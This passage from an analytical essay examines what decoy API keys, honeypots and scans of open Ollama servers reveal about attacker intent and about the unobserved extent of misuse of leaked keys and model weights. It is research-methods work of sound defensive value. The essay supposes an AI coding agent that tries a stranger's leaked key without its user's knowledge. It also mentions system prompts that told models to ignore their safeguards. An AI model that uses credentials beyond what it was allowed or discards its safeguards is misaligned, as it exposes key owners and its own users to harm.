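Harmless finders are common enough to matter when inferring intent from a triggered decoy. GitGuardian constantly scans public code and automatically warns the owners of exposed secrets, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys* describes a public-interest project that searches for exposed keys and reports them.

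A decoy key records only those harmless finders who are willing to test it. UpGuard's *Identity and Access Misstep* (2020) recounts how the security company found an Amazon engineer's credentials on GitHub in January 2020, half an hour after the engineer uploaded them, and reported them to AWS. According to Gizmodo, the analysts didn't test the credentials because doing so would have been illegal. If the credentials had been decoys, the log would have contained no trace of UpGuard.

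To identify harmless scanners, Valeros and colleagues compared the 265,423 addresses that contacted their eight honeypots over 40 days in 2021 with a list of 8,508 known scanners. They classed 0.63% of the addresses as benign, and these produced 3.25% of the traffic. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers compiled the list two years after the traffic and, as they note, scanning organisations often keep their addresses secret.

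About two thirds of the benign addresses were in the most persistent group of visitors, which contacted several honeypots and several services on them. Only 8.3% of all addresses were in that group. A company that surveys the whole internet has to be thorough, so persistence is poor evidence of malice.

### What Codatus inferred about motive

Codatus inferred the intent of visitors to its 75 briefly public repositories from the calls they made. The operation behind 126 of the 139 outside uses only asked AWS which account each key belonged to, a standard test of whether a key works. Codatus calls these visitors "harvesters". Another eight uses came from a machine running TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds and tests leaked secrets. The remaining five came from one machine that listed the account's servers and databases, which Codatus describes as the only "hands-on" activity.

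The evidence doesn't fully support the labels. Someone collecting keys for sale would check repeatedly that they still worked, but so might a security company measuring how quickly owners revoke them. TruffleHog is available to both thieves and defenders. The five "hands-on" calls came through AWS's software kit for Python, so a script could have made them automatically. That visitor did show more interest in the account, but a researcher assessing how serious the leak was might have made the same requests.

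So 134 of the 139 uses, or 96%, give almost no evidence of motive, and they don't show that the visitors were harmless. In the thefts Wiz investigated, somebody did little more than check a key for days before making 800,000 calls with it. peternovakdev, who ran the experiment, later wrote that he had struggled with whether the use of a key was relevant evidence at all. He settled on the narrower claim that anyone who used a key must first have been watching for repositories to become public, "whatever the motive behind it".

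### Recording a chain of acts

A researcher can learn more about intent if the decoy records whether the visitor validates the key, lists what it permits, tries to use it, passes it on or hides their identity. Each of these steps can rule out some harmless explanations.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, describes decoys that captured much of such a chain. On 29 August 2026 a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of decoy AWS credentials from one honeypot. Within ten seconds it was trying to run Amazon's cheapest text-generating model, and it made 19 attempts, all of which AWS refused. While searching for credentials, the program posed as dozens or hundreds of different visitors, including the web crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

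A company that only warns owners about leaked keys has no need to run a model. The false identities are stronger evidence of intent, because an honest surveyor has little reason to pose as xAI's crawler. They are also easy to detect, since xAI publishes the addresses its real crawler uses and these requests came from rented Google machines.

Even this chain does not establish the visitor's purpose. hrbrmstr suggests that the visitor may have been testing keys for resale, looking for free use of a model, or finding out what else the account allowed. A request to a cheap model fits all three. A second operation on the same honeypots gave a better clue, because it checked how many emails the account could send and what its text-message settings were, information that would interest a spammer. *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (2016) says that motivation "often can only be guessed",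 but that a more realistic honeypot may offer some insight.

The second experiment by Izhikevich and colleagues made harmless explanations less plausible at each step. The document in their decoy storage folders gave an email address, so a well-meaning finder could easily warn the owner. The server supposedly belonged to an outside contractor, so a company's invitation to test its own systems wouldn't have covered it. Eight actors still tried to log in, making more than 3,000 attempts in total. Five tried at most eight passwords each, while three tried all thousand versions of the missing code. One of the five was the security-testing firm, which never added a code. Its attempt was unauthorised, but the firm is very unlikely to have meant to rob the contractor. The three who tried every code are much more likely to have been malicious.

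The folder names gave another clue to motive. Folders named after companies with a published procedure for reporting security flaws had visits from about 18 addresses each, compared with 11 for other companies. Some visitors may have been hoping for a reward, and one visitor in the earlier experiment uploaded a guide to testing storage folders for rewards. But technology was the most visited sector, and if technology companies are also more likely to have such a procedure, the sector could explain the difference.

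Passing a key on is the hardest step to observe. *Lessons Learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot* (2007) found that one set of machines guessed passwords and an entirely separate set later logged in with them. The passwords were passed between machines, but this doesn't show that anyone sold them, since one gang could have run both sets.

A skipped step is even weaker evidence of intent. The visitors to Entro's keys never made the usual validation call, and Cabra infers that they were avoiding a call that defenders watch for. But they may not have needed it, since a visitor who wants to run a model can find out whether the key works by requesting the list of available models.

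Inferring intent also depends on how long the decoy lets a visitor continue. Visitors to Mouw's keys gave up once AWS's restrictions blocked their first calls. When visitors tried to start machines with his unrestricted keys, he inferred that they wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Unit 42 had stronger evidence for the same conclusion because it traced a thief who was using exposed keys in a mining operation. Symantec's honeypot captured even rarer evidence, instructions from an attacker's AI agent that included an explicit statement of purpose.

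A visitor's later actions can contradict his claims. *Measuring and Clustering Network Attackers using Medium-Interaction Honeypots* (Shamsi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a visitor who deleted every table in a decoy database and left a ransom note offering to return the data. The log showed that he had never copied it.

### How much one act should change the estimate

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 20% of the visitors to a decoy key are malicious. Of these, 90% list the key's permissions, and so do 30% of the other visitors. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a visitor who lists permissions is malicious is

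(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

Malicious visitors are three times as likely as harmless ones to list permissions, but harmless visitors outnumber malicious ones four to one, so a visitor who lists permissions is still more likely to be harmless. Suppose that half of the malicious visitors who list permissions then try to start a machine, and only 5% of the harmless ones do.

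| | All visitors | List permissions | Then try to start a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 200 | 180 | 90 |
| Others | 800 | 240 | 12 |
| Malicious share | 20% | 43% | 88% |

The second act tells the researcher more than the first because so few harmless visitors do it.

The share of visitors assumed to be malicious at the start matters just as much. If it were 5%, as might be the case on a site full of security scanners, a visitor who listed permissions would have a 14% chance of being malicious. If it were 60%, the chance would be 82%. Researchers could estimate how harmless visitors behave by asking companies such as GitGuardian which calls their scanners make, but they can't get the same information from thieves. None of the planted-key studies reports what share of its visitors was malicious.

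### Cases that a log can't settle

The calculation assumes that the researcher can tell visitors apart. The address used to test Pack's website key had appeared in other attacks, but many customers of the same service share it, so those attacks may have had nothing to do with his visitor. If one customer lists a key's permissions and another later tries to run a model, the shared address can also make them look like a single visitor whose behavior is becoming more suspicious.

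One person who uses many addresses can look like several visitors. To detect this, Izhikevich and colleagues changed the names of their decoy files every hour. If an address requested a file by a name that had never been listed to that address, the name must have come from another address, and they counted the two addresses as one actor. They report that, by this method, 94.6% of actors used a single address and one used 45. But the method would also count two people as one actor if one shared or sold a list of files to the other.

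Shamsi and colleagues grouped addresses that tried the same passwords or typed the same commands. They had no independent record of who controlled the addresses, so they couldn't check how often the groups were right.

Almost all the visitors in Shamsi and colleagues' study were programs, and only 46 of about 2.7 million successful logins showed signs of a person typing. A researcher can assume that an ordinary script does what its operator wanted, but that assumption is weaker for an AI agent. Suppose a developer asks an agent to get a broken project running, and the agent finds a decoy key in someone else's public code and tries it. The log would show an unauthorised call from the developer's address, although he never asked for one and may not know it happened. The agent's instructions could show that he didn't intend the call. A decoy key doesn't receive those instructions, but a decoy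 model server might if the agent used it as its model.

A visitor who only copies a file provides the least evidence of intent. Of the 182 addresses that downloaded the document in Izhikevich and colleagues' experiment, more than 170 never tried the login details. Some may have belonged to researchers who, like UpGuard's analysts, thought it wrong to go further, and others to thieves who were waiting, had no use for a server, or suspected a trap. The same doubt applies to Onaolapo and colleagues' "curious" mailbox visitors.

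### Acting without knowing the motive

Defenders can reply that they don't need to know what a visitor wants. Unit 42 advises revoking any potentially leaked key immediately, and Pack says the first step is to create new keys and deactivate the old ones.

This is good advice for keys. In the invented example, a visitor who doesn't list permissions has only about a 3% chance of being malicious. Cabra cites an estimate that an undetected thief could run up more than $46,000 a day in AI charges. If every malicious visitor did so, the expected loss from this visitor would still be about $1,600 a day. Replacing a key usually costs far less, and an owner who knows a key is public has reason to replace it before anyone tries it.

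The same rule gives bad estimates of misuse because it counts every visit as misuse. Outsiders used the keys in 43% to 56% of Codatus' 75 repositories, but the one visitor who explored the account reached only two of them (2.7%). A researcher who reported the higher figure as the rate of misuse could overstate it at least sixteenfold. The lower figure is also unreliable, since that visitor may have been harmless and some of those who only tested a key may have meant to return.

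The defenders' reply is less help to someone who has lost model weights, because she has nothing to revoke. Her remaining options, such as going to court or warning the authorities, take more effort and depend on who took the file and why. But her storage log shows only that visitors copied the weights, not why they did.

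## How much misuse goes unobserved

Suppose a researcher has confirmed thirty cases in which somebody misused leaked weights, data or keys. To estimate how many cases there were in all, she needs the detection probability, p, which is the chance that a given act of exploitation leaves a trace she can see. On average,

observed misuse = true misuse × p

so she can divide the thirty by p. If p is 0.5, there were about 60 cases, and if p is 0.01, there were about 3,000. Chance matters much less than p does. Thirty observed cases would fit roughly 45 to 80 true ones if she knew that p was 0.5, and roughly 2,000 to 4,300 if she knew that it was 0.01.

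A researcher can't estimate p, the share of misuse cases she learns about, from decoy experiments alone, because the issuer's log shows her every attempt to use a decoy key, which makes p close to 1 by design. She learns that a real leak has been misused only if the misuse leaves a record and the owner checks it, recognises the misuse and discloses it publicly. For example, if the chances of these four steps are 90%, 50%, 40% and 20%, each given that the earlier steps have happened, then p is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 3.6%, and thirty published cases would mean about 830 real ones.

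A company could measure part of this chain by testing itself. If its own staff made unauthorised calls with 40 of its keys and the security team noticed 12, the team's detection rate for that kind of misuse would be about 30%. Real thieves may hide better, so the rate for them could be lower.

The probability of detection also varies from case to case, so the observed cases are not representative of all misuse. Suppose there are 20 conspicuous thefts, each with a 90% chance of detection, and 1,000 quiet ones, each with a 1% chance. A researcher will see about 18 conspicuous thefts and 10 quiet ones, and may conclude that most thieves are reckless.

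### Keys, hosted models and private copies

Nearly every use of a stolen key leaves a record with the issuer, but the record reveals misuse only if someone reads it. None of the victims in the Bedrock thefts that Permiso investigated had turned on prompt logging, so they could learn that someone was using their accounts but not for what purpose. p may therefore be high for unauthorised use of keys but much lower for use with a particular harmful purpose.

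The developer of a hosted model can read the requests sent to it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such a developer can check who its customers are, monitor them for misuse and enforce its rules. The developer is more likely to catch a harmful project if the individual requests look harmful, and a careful customer can spread those requests over several accounts.

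Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models "generally cannot be centrally monitored" and that users can easily switch off any filter supplied with the model. They are discussing models that companies release on purpose, but their argument applies at least as strongly to stolen models, because a thief has another reason to hide.

People discover some misuse of private weights through its effects, such as when a victim reports a fraudulent email. But to count the case, a researcher would have to show that the leaked model wrote the email, rather than a person or one of the many free models. Even if somebody is fairly likely to notice the harm, the chance that anybody traces it to the leak is close to zero.

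So p is probably highest for keys, lower for hosted models and lowest for private weights. That order is fairly certain, but the values are unknown.

### Estimating the unseen from two sensors

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many animals they haven't seen. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) describes how they catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. The share of the second group that already has tags is an estimate of the share of the whole population that they caught the first time.

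Suppose two decoy servers, A and B, record 40 and 30 actors, and 12 actors appear at both. A therefore saw 12 of B's 30 visitors, or 40%. If A also saw 40% of all actors, its 40 visitors imply a total of 100:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂ = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers seen by each sensor, and n₁₂ is the number seen by both. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator.

| | Seen by B | Not seen by B |
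|---|---|---|
| Seen by A | 12 | 28 |
| Not seen by A | 18 | 42 (estimated) |

The two sensors detected 58 different actors, so the estimated total of 100 includes 42 that neither detected. Because the counts are small, the 95% confidence interval for the total is wide, at about 65 to 130, even if all the assumptions hold.

The method rests on four assumptions, and decoys for attackers violate all of them. It assumes that no actor arrives or leaves during the study, and that the researcher can tell when the same actor appears at both sensors. It also assumes that all actors are equally likely to visit a given sensor, and that visiting one doesn't affect the chance of visiting the other.

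*SoK* (2023), a review of honeypots that record a type of flooding attack, warns that capture–recapture works well only if the sensors catch a large share of the population, and that it loses accuracy when the population is transient. Attackers are transient because they start and stop their programs whenever they like. If A runs in March and B in June, actors who quit in April can't appear at both, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high for either month.

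Matching attackers across sensors by internet address is unreliable. The estimate is also too high when an attacker uses a different address at each sensor, and it can be too low when two attackers share an address.

The evidence against equal chances is especially strong. In Valeros and colleagues' study of eight honeypots, 75.80% of the addresses contacted only one honeypot, 10.09% contacted two and 4.03% contacted all eight. If every address had the same independent chance of contacting each honeypot, the first two figures would imply a chance of about 3.7%. The probability of contacting all eight would then be far below one in a billion, yet about 10,700 addresses did so. The population evidently includes some very thorough scanners and many occasional visitors.

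Thorough scanners are likely to appear at both sensors, so they make up most of the overlap and the estimate undercounts everyone else. The estimate is also too low if both sensors offer the same bait, such as free computing power, because they attract the same people and miss anyone who wants something else. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) cautions that unequal chances may bias the total "in complicated ways". If the actors who favoured A tended to avoid B, for instance, the estimate would be too high.

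The method can be tried on the fake Ollama servers that Elzer and colleagues ran. Their simpler decoys drew visits from 1,799 addresses and their more realistic ones from 1,859, with 2,793 different addresses in all. So 865 addresses visited both types, and the formula gives an estimated total of about 3,866, of which about 1,073 visited neither. Each type had one decoy in a commercial cloud and one on a university network, so a program that scanned either network would tend to find both types, which makes the estimate too low. Groups that rotate their addresses make it too high, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger. The estimate also covers addresses that contact open Ollama servers for any reason, not just those that misuse them.

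### Why more data doesn't settle the total

*drpop* (2021), which presents software for these calculations, explains that two lists can identify the total only if the researcher assumes some lack of dependence between them. An odds ratio, written θ, shows how much depends on this assumption. If θ is 2, the odds of visiting B are twice as high for actors who visited A as for those who didn't. The number of actors that neither sensor saw is then

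unseen = θ × 28 × 18 / 12 = 42θ

| Odds ratio θ | Unseen actors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 79 |
| 1 (independent) | 42 | 100 |
| 2 | 84 | 142 |
| 5 | 210 | 268 |

All four rows fit the observed counts of 12, 28 and 18 perfectly, so the researcher can't use those counts to choose among the rows. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that, in general, fixing this kind of dependence places no restriction on the observed data. Running both sensors for longer would make the three counts more precise but would not reveal θ.

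A third sensor would let her estimate how each pair of sensors is related, but she would have to assume no further interaction among all three. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* describes this as one of the two usual solutions and adds that such assumptions become harder to interpret with more than three lists. The other is to measure every feature that affects how likely an actor is to be detected, which is easier to do for hospital patients than for anonymous thieves.

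The estimate leaves out actors who have no chance of visiting any sensor. If 500 groups buy stolen weights privately and never scan the internet, A and B will record the same 58 actors, and the estimate will still be 100.

A researcher could also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two lists of known ones, such as companies' disclosures and criminal cases. But an arrest often forces a company to disclose a theft, and a disclosure can lead to an arrest. The lists would therefore overlap more than independent ones, and the estimate would be too low. Thefts that neither a company nor the police had noticed would be missing from both lists.

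### Visitors who recognise a decoy

Some visitors find a decoy and leave it alone because they suspect what it is. The group that Unit 42 observed seemed to ignore AWS accounts that had repeatedly leaked keys. Experienced attackers are probably the best at recognising decoys, so the data undercounts them more than others. If 20 of 100 thieves are experienced and 15 of those 20 recognise the decoy, the researcher sees 85 thieves, and the experienced share falls from 20% to 6%.

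A decoy that fits its surroundings should fool more people. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) tested a program that tailors decoy credentials to an organisation, using its domain, service names and usual software. The paper compared 32 tailored decoys with 32 generic ones, across eight credential types and four invented organisations. On the paper's own believability score, from 0 to 1, the tailored decoys averaged 0.778 and the generic ones 0.576.

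Weinberg simulated three kinds of scanner instead of testing the decoys on real attackers. The scanners look for telltale generic text, unusual patterns of randomness, and a lack of references to the organisation. The average detection probability was 39.1% for generic decoys and 13% for tailored ones.

Weinberg also reports that "human-evaluator acceptance" rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no people judged the decoys. He calculated acceptance with a formula, counting a decoy as fooling a human reviewer if its believability score reached 0.65. He notes in his limitations section that a larger study with real security professionals would strengthen this measure.

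The test is also partly circular, because the program inserts details about the organisation and the scoring rules reward decoys that contain such details. The rules reward them twice, since the formula for human acceptance depends mostly on the same feature. The published averages are also slightly inconsistent. With Weinberg's stated weights, the four components would give scores of 0.83 and 0.43. Perhaps he published acceptance as a pass rate but used the underlying value in the score.

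*PHANTOM* offers a plausible way to write better decoys but doesn't show how many real thieves recognise generic ones. To find out whether tailoring helps, a researcher could plant tailored and generic decoys at random in the same places and count how many of each get used. If visitors used 60% of the tailored decoys and 40% of the generic ones, recognition would be a likely cause of the difference, though the researcher would still miss anyone who recognised both kinds.

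### Downloads, torrents and modified copies

Researchers who can't observe private use sometimes rely on public counts. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* counts more than 6,000 models on the site whose publishers labelled them as free of safeguards. People or programs downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days, an average of roughly 3,700 times each. ThreatDown doesn't explain how it counted downloads and has no information on who downloaded the models.

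A model's download count can be higher or lower than its number of users, even when nobody inflates it, as somebody apparently did for the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. A developer's test system that downloads a model 50 times a day may add 1,500 downloads a month for one user, while a company that stores one copy for a thousand employees adds a single download. The counter also doesn't record copies people get from friends and mirror sites.

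The public site's download counter also doesn't show what anyone did with the model. The figure would be the same whether one user in 10,000 had a harmful purpose or none did. The counter doesn't include copies stolen from a private storage folder.

For a leak like LLaMA's, a researcher could list downloaders by watching the torrent, since computers that share a torrent can see one another's addresses. She would miss people who joined and left between her checks. If she checks once an hour, she has a 28% chance of seeing someone who downloads the files in 17 minutes and disconnects, but she is certain to see someone who takes 16 hours. Her list will therefore underrepresent people with fast connections, who may also have the hardware to run a large model. It may also include journalists, other researchers and people who never open the files.

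Modified copies are better evidence of use, because somebody had to work with the weights to make one. But a count of published copies leaves out the private ones, and one enthusiast can publish hundreds. It is also hard to tell which model a copy came from if its publisher doesn't say. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing family relationships across a site the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. They add that existing methods mostly assume a single parent and so can't handle models made by merging several others.

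### Scans of open model servers

A scan can find models running on servers open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the company's researchers and Censys, which scans the internet, found 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

That total can mislead, because most of the hosts were never online at the same time. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for the same kind of server every day for a year, except for three days when the scan failed. They found 152,137 addresses in all but only 16,059 on the last day. The median address appeared on five days, and 26.4% appeared on just one. On an average day, about 775 addresses joined the list and 761 left it. Reporting 150,000 open servers would therefore overstate the number online at any moment about tenfold. The total might also count one home computer several times, since internet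 providers often change their customers' addresses.

SentinelLABS found a similar mixture. Its researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once, while the 13% they saw more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

Both scans also miss servers. Xu and colleagues searched from one location and checked only Ollama's standard port on IPv4 addresses. Their scan couldn't find a server behind a firewall or a login page. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so neither scan will detect a thief who runs stolen weights on it with the default settings.

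Matching the two lists of addresses would make a capture–recapture estimate possible. The estimate would have the same problem as one based on two decoys with the same bait, because both teams looked for servers that anyone could reach. It might be a good estimate of the number of these open servers, but it would not cover closed ones.

An open server also isn't necessarily being misused. Xu and colleagues asked each server only for its version and its list of models, so they couldn't see whether anyone was using it. The SentinelLABS project came closer to measuring misuse by reading system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. According to a Reuters report carried by the insurance magazine Carrier Management, the researchers could see these prompts for about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of the visible prompts could enable harmful activity.

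Models with visibly harmful prompts made up 1.9% of all the models observed. The true share would be 1.9% if none of the hidden prompts were harmful and 77% if all of them were. Applying the 7.5% rate among visible prompts to every model assumes that people with harmful aims are no more likely than others to hide their prompts. The prompts are also only instructions, and it is possible that nobody acted on them.

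SentinelLABS also gives a more cautious figure, which it calls a lower bound. It found 201 hosts using a standard "uncensored" prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards. One of its directors, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, compared the situation to an iceberg, but unlike the underwater part of an iceberg, the amount of unobserved misuse can't be calculated from what is visible.

### What a count can bound

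Thirty confirmed cases establish a lower bound of 30 on misuse, provided that each is real misuse of the leaked asset and none is counted twice. Both conditions need checking. If five of the cases involve a model that anyone could download legally, the bound falls to 25.

The same records give an upper bound on the time to first use. If the earliest confirmed use came 40 days after exposure, the true first use came on day 40 or earlier. When the exposure date is uncertain, the researcher has to count from the earliest possible date. If the 40 days were counted from when the owner noticed the exposure, and the files might have been open for 30 days before that, the bound becomes 70 days. Evidence found later, such as a forum post from day 12, can lower the bound, but no number of further cases can rule out use on the first day.

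An upper bound on total misuse requires a minimum value for p, the probability that a given act is detected. If a key issuer could show that it detects at least 10% of misuse, thirty detected cases would suggest at most about 300 in total, or about 400 with an allowance for chance. For weights that people run privately, nobody has a defensible minimum. Even a count of zero is only weak evidence that misuse is rare. If p were 1%, the formula used for untouched decoys gives a 5% chance that 298 acts of misuse would all go undetected.

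Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If researchers confirm 30 cases one year and 60 the next, misuse may have doubled, or it may have stayed the same while p rose from 1% to 2%. A company can expect to find more cases if it hires more investigators, and few or none if it stops looking, even if the amount of misuse doesn't change.
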